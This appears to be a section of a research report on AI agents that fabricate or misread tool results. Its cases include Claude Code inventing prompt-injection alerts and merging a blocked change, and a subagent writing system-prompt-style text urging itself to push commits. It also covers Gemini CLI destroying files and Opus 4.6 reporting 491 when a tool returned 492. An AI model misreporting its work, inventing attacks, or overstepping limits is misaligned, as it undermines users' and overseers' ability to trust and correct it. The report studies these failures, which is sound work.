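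### Why a false alarm looks like an attack

In three other cases, the agent invented an attack. In two of them, it falsely reported a prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in data that an agent will read. In the third, the agent itself produced text that looked like a prompt injection.

A user who sees such a report has good reason to suspect an intruder. Agents read emails, web pages and other people's code, and some of that material is hostile. The Daily Claude, a newsletter, relays a case in which the website The Cutting Room Floor served Claude Code an instruction to erase its working directory. Users posted screenshots of what the agent had seen, and a second user said the site had done the same thing about a week earlier. That report had a source others could examine, whereas in the three cases below, a search for the source found nothing.

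### Huber's session of 30 May

*When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up* is an account of one night's work by Jeff Huber, who writes as therealjhuber. He was building an app with Claude Code, which wrote the changes, and OpenAI's Codex, which reviewed them. Most changes were merged into the main code automatically once they passed. Huber had used Opus 4.7 for about ten days before switching to Opus 4.8 when it came out on Thursday, and the trouble began in the early hours of Saturday.

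Codex had reviewed a change to the documentation and returned the verdict "BLOCKED", with one finding. Claude Code put the commands to read the verdict and merge the change in the same batch, so it merged the change before seeing the verdict. At 02:32, the agent accurately reported this mistake. Anthropic warns that Claude may occasionally batch calls that depend on each other, although it normally puts them in separate turns.

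Five minutes later, while writing the description of a follow-up change, the agent added a note that it had encountered a prompt injection when reading a documentation file. The injection was supposedly meant to make it create a shortcut in git, the program that tracks versions of the code. The agent also wrote in the note that the text was not in the actual file and that nothing had been executed. At 02:39, before publishing the description, the agent searched for text resembling an injection, found none and wrote that it had invented the note.

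At 02:51, the agent reported the attack again. This time it said the hostile text was in a file of Codex's review output, and it quoted a command that would have created a shortcut for saving changes with git's usual checks switched off. It asked Huber what to do, and he chose to investigate the injection first. He then asked whether it was real. The agent searched both review files, found no match and replied, "I hallucinated it. It is not real."

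Huber next asked the agent for a handoff document that a fresh session could start from, and said the document must contain no hallucinations. The agent wrote that a query had returned a long run of consecutive numbers. When it reread the document at 03:01, it reported that the query had actually returned an empty list twice.

The agent's report of an intruder was probably not a cover story for merging code that a reviewer had blocked. The report came a few minutes after the merge, so an outside investigator who saw only part of this record might suspect sabotage. But the agent had admitted the bad merge before it first mentioned an attack, and its note said that the supposed attack had done nothing, so the story didn't excuse the merge.

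The best evidence against a real intruder is that searches did not find the hostile text in the files the agent had named. The agent had also attributed the same attack first to one file and then to another. Its admission that it invented the attack adds little evidence by itself, because a model that invents an attack can also give a false account of having invented it.

However, the agent ran those searches itself and also extracted the quotations in Huber's article from its own transcript. An independent search of the recorded tool results would be stronger evidence, because they would contain any hostile text that had reached the model through a tool.

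Huber suggests several causes. The session was very long, and Claude Code had compacted its history repeatedly. Each turn included a list of 127 tasks and an operating manual full of warnings about prompt injection. Some tools were also returning unreliable output that night. The agent wrote that it sent more commands when one returned nothing. This fits the GitHub reports about empty results, but it is an after-the-fact explanation of one session.

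### An email that the agent wrote itself

An article by madewithlove describes an agent that sorted its author's email. Whenever a message arrived, an automated workflow started Claude to read it, decide what to do with it and send a short summary through Telegram. One Sunday the author received an alert about a prompt injection, but the inbox held no message containing one. The only email that had arrived around that time confirmed a registration for an online conference.

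Claude had saved a transcript of the run, so the author could reconstruct what happened. The agent first looked for its email-reading script in the wrong folder, and the command failed. It then made more than 25 calls in about 90 seconds. Many of them, such as "echo hello" and "echo ping", only checked that the command line still worked. Users described similar test commands in issue 64247.

The agent eventually found the script and retrieved the email. The result was about 52 KB, so Claude Code saved it to a file and showed the model a 2 KB preview. The preview listed the size of the message body as zero, which is normal for a multipart email because its text is stored in parts further down. The preview ended before those parts. The result was real but easy to misread, and the agent never opened the saved file to see the rest.

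Gmail encodes the text of an email in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so the agent's next step was to run a decoding program on the encoded text. It had no encoded text, so it made up an email containing hostile instructions, written in base64, and passed that to the decoder. The decoder correctly converted it to readable text.

This is harder to detect than the invented test results because a real program ran and returned real output. The harness log would show a successful command followed by exactly the text the agent reported, so checking only whether the tool ran would reveal nothing wrong. The invented content was in the argument the agent gave the tool, and an investigator could find it by comparing that argument with the saved email.

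The inbox and the transcript showed that the agent had invented the instructions. The false email also named one of the author's projects, which the conference confirmation did not mention, so the agent had probably taken the name from elsewhere in its context. The agent raised a false alarm, and madewithlove describes no case of it obeying instructions it had invented. The article doesn't name the model version, so this case can't be attributed to Opus 4.8.

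The article suggests that the agent invented an attack rather than an ordinary newsletter because its training included many examples of email agents encountering prompt injections, and because the warnings in its instructions made the idea more prominent. Huber offers much the same explanation for his session. Neither author tested this explanation, for instance by repeating the run without the warnings.

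Another, simpler reason invented attacks feature in these accounts is that an alert about an attack makes a user open the log. If the agent had invented a dull newsletter and archived it, the author might never have noticed. Invented attacks could therefore make up most of the published cases even if they are a small share of all inventions.

### A subagent that argued against its instructions

The third case involved a subagent, an agent that another agent starts to handle part of a job. A developer running Opus 4.8 asked one to read the open issues in a code repository and report which were ready to work on. The developer stated several times in the request that the subagent must not change anything.

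The subagent ran no commands. Its first output was a text written like a system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. According to the text, the task was really a test in an experimental environment, a capable agent would recognise that it had outgrown the read-only rule, and the right response was to commit changes and push them to the shared repository. The subagent had invented the environment and its grader, and the text listed the wrong model as its author.

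The parent agent took this for a prompt injection, discarded it and did the work itself. A human would probably have concluded the same, because the text read like something an attacker had planted. If the subagent had acted on its own argument, the unwanted changes in the repository would have looked like sabotage.

The developer searched the repository, the agent's configuration files and the GitHub issues, but did not find the text in any of them. The transcript recorded the text as the model's own output. The timing is even stronger evidence, because the subagent had not yet called any tool and so had not read any issue where an attacker could have hidden instructions. The phrasing appeared only in this incident among more than 40 session transcripts on the same machine.

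Ruling out an intruder doesn't explain why the model wrote the text. The text argues for disobeying the user, and a model that acted on that argument would be doing something its operator had forbidden. But this subagent stopped after writing it, and a second attempt at the same task went normally, so this single output doesn't show a lasting aim.

The developer suspects that a contradiction in the set-up prompted the text. The instructions forbade changes, but the harness gave the subagent hundreds of tools that could make them. The model may have resolved the conflict by imitating the many accounts of tests and jailbreaks in its training data. The permission settings required human approval for any commit or push, but they allowed the agent to merge existing proposals without it. By luck, no proposals were open at the time.

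### Was Opus 4.7 free of the problem?

Several users advised going back to Opus 4.7. yurukusa, citing issue 64153, writes that people who did so found the fabrication "not present (or far rarer)". Similarly, Huber used the older model for about ten days and reports serious trouble only after switching to Opus 4.8. The subagent that wrote its own jailbreak was also running on Opus 4.8.

The cited issue, 64153, only weakly supports a claim about fabrication. Yurukusa's other article lists it under excessive token use, and The Prompt Shelf describes it as a report of a simple task that used about 46,000 output tokens. Users may well have found that Opus 4.7 used fewer tokens, but that would not show that it invented fewer results. Yurukusa also acknowledges that he has no controlled test showing that the older model solves either problem.

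According to edhiblemeer, Opus 4.7 had a similar bug with malformed calls, issue 61133, which has since been closed as fixed. Tech Jack Solutions interprets Anthropic's launch announcement for Opus 4.8 as including tool-calling failures among the faults of 4.7 that the new model was meant to correct. A malformed call is a different fault from a fabricated result, but it leaves the model without tool output, and users saw Opus 4.8 invent output in that situation. The cancelled batches of early May created the same situation before Opus 4.8 was available.

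Anthropic also reported better alignment results for Opus 4.8 than for 4.7 at launch. But alignment tests cover a broad range of unwanted behaviour, so a model can do well overall and still have a specific weakness after cancelled tool calls.

The software around the new model also changed when it was released. According to Anthropic's changelog, a shorter system prompt became the default for Opus 4.8 but not for 4.7 on 28 May. On the same day, Claude Code made streaming tool execution, previously controlled by a setting, permanent for all users. A user who compared the new model with memories of the old one was therefore comparing two different set-ups. Even switching between the models on the same day would have changed the system prompt.

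Huber noticed more errors as his session grew, and edhiblemeer's broken calls persisted until the history was cleared. A user who returns to Opus 4.7 in a new session may therefore credit the model with an improvement that came from removing the confusing history.

The reports make it plausible that Opus 4.8 fabricated results more often than Opus 4.7, but they don't support the claim that Opus 4.7 never did. A fair comparison would run both models with the same system prompt and Claude Code version, cancel the same calls in the same batches, and count how often each model reported output it never received.

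## Stale, empty and failed results read as good ones

An agent can also go wrong when a tool has run and returned genuine output. It may rely on output that is out of date, treat an empty reply as a good result, or carry on after a command that did nothing. These errors are harder to spot in a log than Claude Code's invented test results, because the log contains a real call and a real reply.

### How an old reading comes to stand for the present

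The second agent in the port example answered at step 60 from a status reading it had taken at step 3. In a loop like Codex's, that reading is still in the context, and nothing marks it as expired when the port changes. The model can judge the reading's age only from the order of the text.

The agent's own actions can also make a reading out of date. Suppose an agent lists the files in a project, renames a folder twenty steps later, and then tries to open a file under the old path. The old path stands in the context word for word, whereas the agent has to work out the new one by combining the listing with the rename. In this case the mistake comes to light at once, since the file is no longer there. But if the agent merely tells the user where the file is, no tool will contradict it. (A model may also trust a figure it worked out earlier over one that a tool has just returned.)

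In long runs, the harness may also have replaced the history with a summary. Suppose the agent disabled port 12 at step 40 to test a cable, but the summary reads "configured port 12, status up" and omits the later change. If the agent had reported the port as up while it still had the full history, an investigator could fault it for overlooking step 40. Once it has only the summary, the same report is faithful to its context, and rereading that context more carefully would not help.

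A commenter in a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage lost a file in a similar way. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, mangled the file while editing it, then wrote that it would delete the file and "recreate it from memory". By then its context no longer held enough of the original to do so. This is one user's recollection of one session, but such a loss could happen without any unusual fault.

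A reading can also be old before it reaches the agent, because many tools return stored data. A monitoring system might poll a switch every five minutes and answer status queries with the latest result. An agent that asks at 10:04 receives the state from 10:00, though the transcript and the harness log both record a new call. If the reply includes the time of the poll and the agent ignores it, the agent has misread the reply. If the reply omits the time, the agent couldn't have known the state was old, and the fault lies with the tool.

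*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes this problem in industrial software and proposes a partial remedy. While testing a system with several agents, Chethan, who works at Siemens Digital Industries Software, found that nothing kept them on the same version of the equipment list. His design fixes one version for each session and attaches its number to every result. A reader can then tell whether a result is out of date, but only by comparing its number with the current version. Because the version is fixed, an agent would not learn of a machine that engineers added during the session.

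### False assumptions in 4,398 coding runs

In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) counted how often coding agents act on a wrong picture of their surroundings. They used public records of 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, which repairs bugs in Python projects, and kept at most one failed and one successful run per issue. This left 3,560 failed runs and 838 successful ones.

Their definition starts from the fact that every tool call takes something for granted. The command "python reproduce.py", for example, assumes that the current folder contains a file of that name. Let $s$ be the state of the workspace just before the call $a$, and let $\phi(a)$ be the set of conditions that the call assumes. A test $\psi(p, s)$ returns true or false for each condition $p$. The false assumptions are then

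$$H(a, s) = \{\, p \mid p \in \phi(a),\ \psi(p, s) = \text{false} \,\}$$

Shan and colleagues count a tool call as hallucinated if this set contains anything. In one of their examples, the agent tried to import "env" from a module that exports only "Env". In another, it looked for "textual.src" in a project where the folder path is "src/textual".

The definition compares the call with the true state, not with what the agent believed. It therefore covers agents that guessed, relied on an old listing or misread a new one, without distinguishing between them.

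To find such calls, the researchers first used software to pick out commands that failed when they ran and editor commands that the harness rejected. Two of them then compared each candidate with the workspace at that moment, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 calls, or about 8 per cent, were hallucinated.

At least one such call occurred in 43.9 per cent of the runs, including 46.6 per cent of failed runs and 32.3 per cent of successful ones. Failed runs were nearly twice as long, averaging 30 calls against 16, and so had more opportunities for a mistake. The difference may therefore not mean that false assumptions make an agent fail. The gap is narrower per call, with 8.2 per cent of calls hallucinated in failed runs and 6.2 per cent in successful ones.

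| What the call wrongly assumed | Share of hallucinated calls (%) | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| A path given to the editor | 36.2 | 946 |
| An importable module or package | 24.5 | 689 |
| A function or other name in the code | 17.5 | 471 |
| The form of the tool call itself | 12.7 | 101 |
| A file, path or current folder in a command | 7.2 | 249 |
| The open file or a valid line number in the editor | 2.0 | 131 |
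| A software version | 0.04 | 1 |

Shan and colleagues sorted the calls by what the agent assumed, not by where the assumption came from, so none of these categories corresponds to replay. A wrong path may come from a listing the agent read before it moved the file, which would be a replayed observation. It may equally come from a guess about how Python projects are usually laid out. The editor category looks most like replay, since an edit can make an old line number invalid, but an agent can also pick a number that is too high.

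The study therefore gives no figure for replay, and 43.9 per cent isn't an upper limit, because the study counted only calls that failed visibly. The count leaves out an agent that reads a settings file, doesn't notice a later change and successfully starts a program with the old settings, because this produces no error. It also leaves out an agent that answers a question about port 12 from memory, because that agent makes no call.

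Even when a failure was visible, the agents used extra steps and tokens. Shan and colleagues traced 1,606 episodes in which they could identify what the agent was trying to reach. In 1,120 of them, the agent eventually made a correct call, after a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30 per cent, it never retried, carried on for a median of 18 more steps and then failed the task.

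### Checking a call before it runs

StateMirror is also the name of the program that Shan and colleagues wrote to catch these calls. It sits between the model and the harness and works as follows:

1. It converts the proposed call to a standard form that includes the current folder and any Python script the call would run.
2. It extracts the assumptions by parsing the command and the code. From the line "from dvc import DVC", for instance, it derives that a package dvc must exist and must define the name DVC.
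3. It checks each assumption against the workspace without changing anything.
4. If one is false, it warns the model about the exact mismatch before the call runs.

If StateMirror can't determine a value or test a condition, it lets the call through.

The researchers tested StateMirror on 2,508 calls from failed runs of four agent systems, of which 1,401 rested on a false assumption. StateMirror flagged 72.2 per cent of these, and 94 per cent of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.817. The best of three language models that judged the same calls from a description of the workspace scored 0.604. The models were a weak baseline, though, since a crude rule that flagged every call with a checkable assumption scored 0.728. The rule did well partly because more than half of the test calls were bad.

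The live trial is more informative, because most calls in ordinary work are fine. In that trial, StateMirror checked 3,829 calls and issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged calls then failed. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with at least 14 seconds for the language models.

StateMirror's false alarms in the main test had much the same cause as the agents' errors, which was reliance on out-of-date state. Many concerned files that the call itself or an earlier step had created while running. The researchers had rebuilt the workspace from the recorded edits, so these files were missing from the copy that StateMirror inspected.

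With StateMirror blocking bad calls on 79 tasks, the agent used 15.8 per cent less time and 11.8 per cent fewer tokens. It solved 48 of the tasks, the same number as without the blocking. On these tasks, assumptions that led to visible errors slowed the agent but did not reduce the number of bugs it fixed. The rates come from Python repairs in a collection of runs that the company Nebius published in 2024, and they are weak evidence of how often the models of 2026 make such mistakes.

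### When conditions change during a run

A proper test of replay would change something without telling the agent and then see whether it checked again. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a partial version of this test. It gave 21 models, most of them small and openly available, 199 short tasks that each required a tool call. In one part, the harness intercepted the first call and returned an error instead of the result: a timeout, a refused login, a server fault, a limit on requests, garbled data or a message that a parameter was no longer valid. The model then had another turn and earned full credit if it tried again with the correct tool.

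These runtime errors reduced accuracy by roughly 30 per cent, whereas typing errors and rephrased questions or tool descriptions reduced it by less than 5 per cent. Larger models were not reliably better. Training seems to remove some of the weakness. A small model trained on altered questions and tool descriptions, but never on runtime errors, recovered about 27 per cent of the lost accuracy.

Only the message about the parameter resembles a change in the environment, and it identifies what changed. The technician who disables port 12 from another terminal sends no such message. If models often fail to recover when the harness reports a problem, they may not do better when it reports nothing, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure this. Retrying after an error is also a different skill from suspecting that an old reading is out of date. The scoring rewards repeating the call, which is reasonable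 for a weather query, but after a payment times out, an agent should first check whether it went through.

### Zero rows at the bonding station

An empty reply can mislead an agent even if it is completely up to date. Chethan's agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and answered questions about a simulated aircraft-parts factory. During development, someone asked it about defects at the bonding station, where the line joins parts with adhesive. The error developed as follows:

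1. The tool for defect reports accepted any text as the name of a station. The database listed the bonding station as S4.
2. The model wrote "BOND-1", a plausible name that did not exist in the factory.
3. The tool searched the defect records for entries whose station was BOND-1.
4. The database found no such entries and returned zero rows, with no error.
5. The agent took this to mean that the station had recorded no failures, and reported that its quality was excellent.

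The bonding station in fact had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

The database correctly returned no rows, because it held no defects for BOND-1. But the same search returns the same empty table for a station that doesn't exist as for one with a perfect record. In Gurram's experiment with altered arguments, an attentive agent could have noticed a wrong city because the forecast named it, whereas an empty table contains no such clue. The BOND-1 case is a misread observation, though it began with an invented argument.

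Chethan's description of the answer is not entirely consistent. He writes that the answer included a chart of failure modes and mentioned excessive curing temperatures, but also that it reported no defects. If the query returned nothing, the agent must have invented the chart as well.

He then ran an experiment on six simulated operations, including a drug factory, a bottling plant and a warehouse. In each, he asked the agent 12 everyday questions, one for each tool, and he ran all 72 under two conditions. In one, the tools accepted any text as an identifier. In the other, the model had to choose from a list of existing identifiers.

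With free text, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers, or 43 per cent. The invented ones included "TABLET-PRESS-1" in the drug factory and "PICK-ZONE-A" in the warehouse. The rate ranged from 33 to 50 per cent across the six operations, but each operation had 12 questions, so that is a difference of only two. With the list, the model invented none and answered all 72 questions correctly.

Chethan's text and results table disagree about the free-text condition. According to the text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers returned empty results, which the agent took to mean "no data available" or "no issues found", and the other four caused database errors. The table lists 27 empty results separately from the 31 inventions and attributes them to valid queries. Chethan also writes that only 14 identifiers matched the database, which would leave 58 that did not. The true rate of invention could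 therefore be higher than 43 per cent, and it is uncertain how many invented identifiers led the agent to conclude wrongly that there was no data or no issue.

The free-text condition was also very hard. The questions used names such as "bonding station", and a model can hardly guess that the database calls it S4. Supplying the valid names in any form would probably lead to far fewer invented identifiers, and Chethan himself expects that an ordinary list of permitted values would remove most of them. His system also attaches information to each identifier, such as the station's failure codes and the certificates its operators need. The experiment did not test the list without these additions, or compare it with giving the model examples of valid names. It supports the modest but useful conclusion that a model should not have to supply identifiers from memory.

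Chethan's system also checks identifiers when the agent makes a call. If the agent asks for BOND-1, the software rejects the call before it reaches the database and returns an error listing the six valid names, and the agent tries again with S4. Without this check, the database would have returned an empty result that looked like good news.

Even with a valid identifier, an empty result can be ambiguous. Zero rows for S4 may mean that the station had no defects, that there are no records for the dates queried, or that the latest records haven't arrived yet. Singh's agents faced the same ambiguity when a broken tool returned an empty list of transactions with a success code. A tool could reduce the ambiguity by also reporting how much it searched, so that an agent could distinguish "0 defects in 410 inspections", which supports a clean report, from "0 defects in 0 inspections", which doesn't.

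### The folder that was never there

In July 2025, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, appears to have destroyed files because it assumed that a command had worked. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, was trying it out. Slashdot reports that he described himself as a "curious product manager" rather than a developer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July and links to his bug report on GitHub and to what it calls a purported record of the session.

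Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move its files to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder, then ran a command to move the files there, and reported success. According to LatestLY, Gupta could not find the new folder and saw that the old one was empty. He asked the agent to put the files back, and it tried to move them out of the new folder, which did not exist. It eventually gave up and wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically."

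Gupta's explanation depends on the fact that the Windows command "move" also renames files. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. If nothing of that name exists, the command takes the destination as the file's new name. With three files, the loss would then unfold like this:

| Step | Left in the original folder | The file now called "anuraag_xyz project" |
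|---|---|---|
| mkdir fails | notes.txt, app.py, data.csv | Does not exist |
| notes.txt is moved | app.py, data.csv | Contains the notes |
| app.py is moved | data.csv | Contains the program; the notes are gone |
| data.csv is moved | Nothing | Contains the data; the program is gone |

Only the last file survives, under the name intended for the folder. Each move did something the command is designed to do, so an agent that saw three successful moves would have had no reason to stop.

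This account is Gupta's inference, and it may be wrong. He wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and that an AI had helped him with the analysis. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database repeats his account as the technical explanation, but several people in the discussion on frontpage disputed it.

Their main objection is that the agent moved all the files with a single command, using a wildcard (a symbol that stands for every file). One commenter reports that Windows rejects such a command if the destination isn't a folder, with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another says Windows creates the missing folder, so nothing would have been overwritten. A third points out that the renamed file should have been left behind, but the command output showed no such file. Windows also normally asks for confirmation before overwriting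 a file, but not when the command runs from a batch file (a stored list of commands), which the agent may have used.

The agent's confession doesn't establish what happened. The agent guessed that mkdir had "likely failed silently" and wrote that the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". In Gupta's account they were overwritten, a difference that matters to anyone hoping to recover them. Listing the parent folder right after the moves would have shown whether it held a new folder, a single file or neither.

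The cause of the mkdir failure is also unknown. One commenter wondered whether the agent's own restrictions had blocked it, since the new folder was meant to be outside the project directory. The accounts do indicate that the agent acted as though the folder existed without confirming that it did. This report classes the case as a replayed observation because the agent treated an expectation as the current state. If mkdir returned an error that the agent ignored, the case would also involve a misreading.

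The danger Gupta described is real, whatever happened on his computer. A commenter tried to move one file to a missing folder on Linux, where the equivalent command is "mv". The command renamed the file to the folder's name and returned exit status 0, which signals success. The command failed when given several files at once. But an agent that moved its files one at a time could lose all but the last, because each would get the same name and "mv" by default overwrites an existing file without a prompt.

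Another commenter showed that ending the destination with a backslash can prevent this. Windows then treats the destination only as a folder, so if the folder is missing, the command fails with "The system cannot find the path specified" and moves no files.

### Which check would have exposed the error

A harness that checks for errors would have missed many of these failures. The port reading was correct when the agent took it, the search for BOND-1 was a valid query, and a rename is a successful operation. Even if mkdir did return an error, the moves that followed may not have.

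The agent could have found each mistake by checking the current state, but each mistake required a different check. For port 12, running the status command again would be enough, provided the answer came from the switch and not from a stored copy. Repeating the query about BOND-1 would return zero rows again and seem to confirm the first result, so the agent would have to ask which stations exist. In Gupta's case, the agent needed to list the destination after mkdir and before the first move, because a later listing could reveal the loss but could not undo an overwrite.

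Software can do some of this checking without relying on the model. StateMirror and Chethan's system both compare the details of a proposed call with what exists, and are quick enough to check every call. But neither checks the sentence "port 12 is up" in a final answer, because that sentence isn't a proposed call.

StateMirror's rules might also have allowed the moves that lost Gupta's files. When a call creates a new file, the rules generally require only that the parent folder exists, as it did here. Moving a file to an unused name is a valid way to rename it, and you can't tell from the command alone that the agent believed the name belonged to a folder. An operator can avoid this ambiguity by making the harness check that the destination folder exists before any move, and by giving the agent a separate command for renaming.

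## The tool returned 492 and the model reported 491

The records of a run may not show whether an agent misread "down" or lied about it, but the company that trained the model can also examine the numbers the model computes as it writes. Anthropic did this before it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, after finding that the model sometimes received one result from a tool and reported another. Section 6.3.2 of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's public account of its pre-release tests, describes the investigation.

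### A rigged tool and a correct answer

Anthropic found the behaviour through automated audits, which put Opus 4.6 through many staged situations. When a tool returned an inaccurate or surprising result, the model sometimes claimed that the tool had returned the expected one. In the example Anthropic examined closely, a user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The right answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491.

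*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) analyses the same case again. It adds that the system prompt described the tool's output as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told the model to report results accurately. The model therefore broke an instruction when the user could not easily notice.

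The correct answer was 491, but the model misled the user about the tool's output. The two accounts differ slightly on how. Anthropic writes that the model claimed the tool had produced 491, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that it reported 491 as the answer without mentioning the conflict. Either way, the user would assume that a program had confirmed the figure. The same behaviour would be harmful if the model's own arithmetic were wrong and the tool were right, or if an agent expected port 12 to be up and the switch returned "down".

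### Features linked to deception

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. The model predicts the next token from these lists, but a person can't read them directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large, fixed set:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $d_i$ is one pattern, and $f_i$ is how strongly that pattern is present. Most $f_i$ are zero. Each pattern is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts in which it is strongest and the next words it makes more likely. For example, one feature in Opus 4.6 makes "Russia" and "Moscow" more likely, so Anthropic labelled it as representing Russia.

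Anthropic trained its autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. In their first analysis of the false report, the researchers found active features related to bugs and deception, so they asked whether the model meant to mislead the user.

These features were a reason to investigate, but they did not establish that the model intended to deceive. A feature's label summarises the texts that activate it, and a deception feature may activate on any text that involves a false statement, whether or not the model intends to make one. The bug features could have activated because the tool had returned a wrong answer.

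### Two paths to the answer

To find out what produced the number, the researchers computed an attribution graph. Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible next token a score. The graph estimates which features raised or lowered the chosen token's score and which earlier features activated those, tracing the influences back to the words of the prompt.

The map depends on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its context when it writes a new token. In this case, the graph suggested the following sequence:

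1. While reading the user's question, before it called the tool, the model worked out the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active there.
2. The tool returned 492, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 became active on that result.
3. When the model wrote its reply, it attended to both places. The tool's result raised the score of the wrong answer, and the earlier calculation raised the score of the right one.
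4. The earlier calculation had the stronger influence, so the model wrote 491.

Anthropic concluded that the model reported the wrong number because it attended to this earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive. In this report's terms, this is a replayed observation, because the model presented an earlier expectation as the current result. The tool's reply did influence the score, so the model had not failed to notice it.

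The case also complicates the idea that an agent plans and acts from a single belief $b_t$. Opus 4.6 represented both 491 and 492 just before it wrote the answer, and it may not have been unified enough to have "really" believed just one of them.

An attribution graph only estimates cause and effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that it uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in a feature would alter the output. A more direct test would suppress the feature for 91 during the run and check whether the model then reported 492. Neither account describes such a test for this case.

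### Turning activations into sentences

An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by further training a copy of the model under study. They run the original model on some text, insert its activations into the oracle's input in place of ordinary words, and ask the oracle a question about them, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment.

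The oracle that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6 took the activation at one token and wrote a free description of it, without being given a question. In one demonstration, the text was the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. From the activation at the end of that line, the oracle described a children's rhyme whose next line would probably involve a rabbit, though the first line did not mention one.

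Anthropic promised to explain the training later, and the oracle was evidently a version of the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe in May, since they report using it in the same pre-release audit. Their method trains two models together. One turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the other, called the reconstructor and written AR, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version:

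$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

A description that omits important information makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training favours informative descriptions. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. But the method does not check whether each sentence in a description is true, so a description with an invented detail can still produce a good reconstruction.

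### After the model had written 491

The attribution graph explains how the number got into the reply. The researchers also examined the tokens just after the reported answer and found evidence that looked worse for the model. Features for deception, false information and deliberate errors became active there.

On the token after "491", one of the oracle's descriptions was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Another described the assistant as trying to give a "subtly wrong answer". But 491 was arithmetically correct, so "wrong" makes sense only if it refers to the mismatch with the tool's output, or if the model had by then come to treat 492 as the right answer.

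Finally, the researchers sampled the user's next turn. A chat model normally writes only the assistant's messages, but it can also continue the conversation as the user, predicting what a person would say next. After the false report, the sampled replies included "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

A realistic user would have had little reason to question the answer, since it was correct and the system prompt had said that the user could not see the tool's output. The sampled user's doubt may well reflect the conflict between 492 and 491 in the model's context. But people often ask chatbots whether they are sure, and Anthropic does not report how often the sampled users asked this when the tool had returned 491 and the model reported it faithfully.

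Anthropic concluded that the model attended to its earlier answer and wrote it, then recognised the discrepancy and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading or even deceptive.

### In what sense it was an error

The evidence supports different conclusions about what caused the false report and how the model represented it afterwards. If the attribution graph is right, competition between two numbers caused the report, without the model needing a plan to mislead anyone. That supports calling the report an error. It was not malicious in the sense used here, because no evidence points to an aim that the operators would reject.

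However, a model writes one token at a time and can correct itself in the next sentence. After writing 491, Opus 4.6 could have added that the tool had returned 492. If it already represented its statement as deceptive and still didn't correct it, the reply as a whole was closer to a knowing misreport, even though the model had first written 491 by mistake.

This is a weaker charge than planning a lie, and the evidence for it is weaker too. The activity after "491" suggests that the model contained information about the mismatch, but it does not show that the model used this information when deciding whether to correct itself. Anyone reading the transcript could notice the mismatch, and the model might represent it in the same way if someone else had written the reply. Chen and colleagues found that models often leave a false step in their own reasoning unchallenged, so a model's failure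 to correct itself is poor evidence that it chose to stay silent.

The false report probably began as an error, and the model probably registered the mismatch afterwards. It is unclear whether it knowingly left the user with a false impression.

### Could the oracle have invented the deception?

An oracle is a language model and can fabricate, like the agents it describes. Karvonen and colleagues warn that theirs often guesses wrongly and answers even when its confidence is low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Its claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than those about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

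By that standard, the oracle's broad theme, that something is false or misleading, deserves more trust than its exact wording. But the researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, which they could read themselves. They had no equivalent way to check claims about the model's internal reasoning.

The descriptions may also reflect the tool's early training. Before the main training, the researchers trained it on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This could make the tool more likely to describe a thought that merely fits the text.

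*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes a related problem called text inversion. An activation contains information about the words before it, so an oracle can recover those words and answer by reading them. In the 491 case, an oracle that recovered "the tool returned 492" and "the assistant reported 491" could itself infer that the report was misleading. Its description would then be little evidence of whether the model had drawn the same conclusion.

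They tested this with 54 short pieces of text that appeared word for word both in runs where the model had all the information it needed to solve a problem and in runs where some was missing. The oracle gave the same classification for both in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly named what was missing. In another test, the oracle had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems from the model's activations, but it kept predicting 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.

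These results concern question-answering oracles for the Qwen3 models, so they don't directly measure the reliability of Anthropic's tool. They may also understate how good the oracles were. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that the Qwen oracles tended to answer "No" to every yes-or-no question. On one test for flattery of the user, an oracle was right only half the time, but the relative probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" still distinguished the cases fairly well (AUC 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

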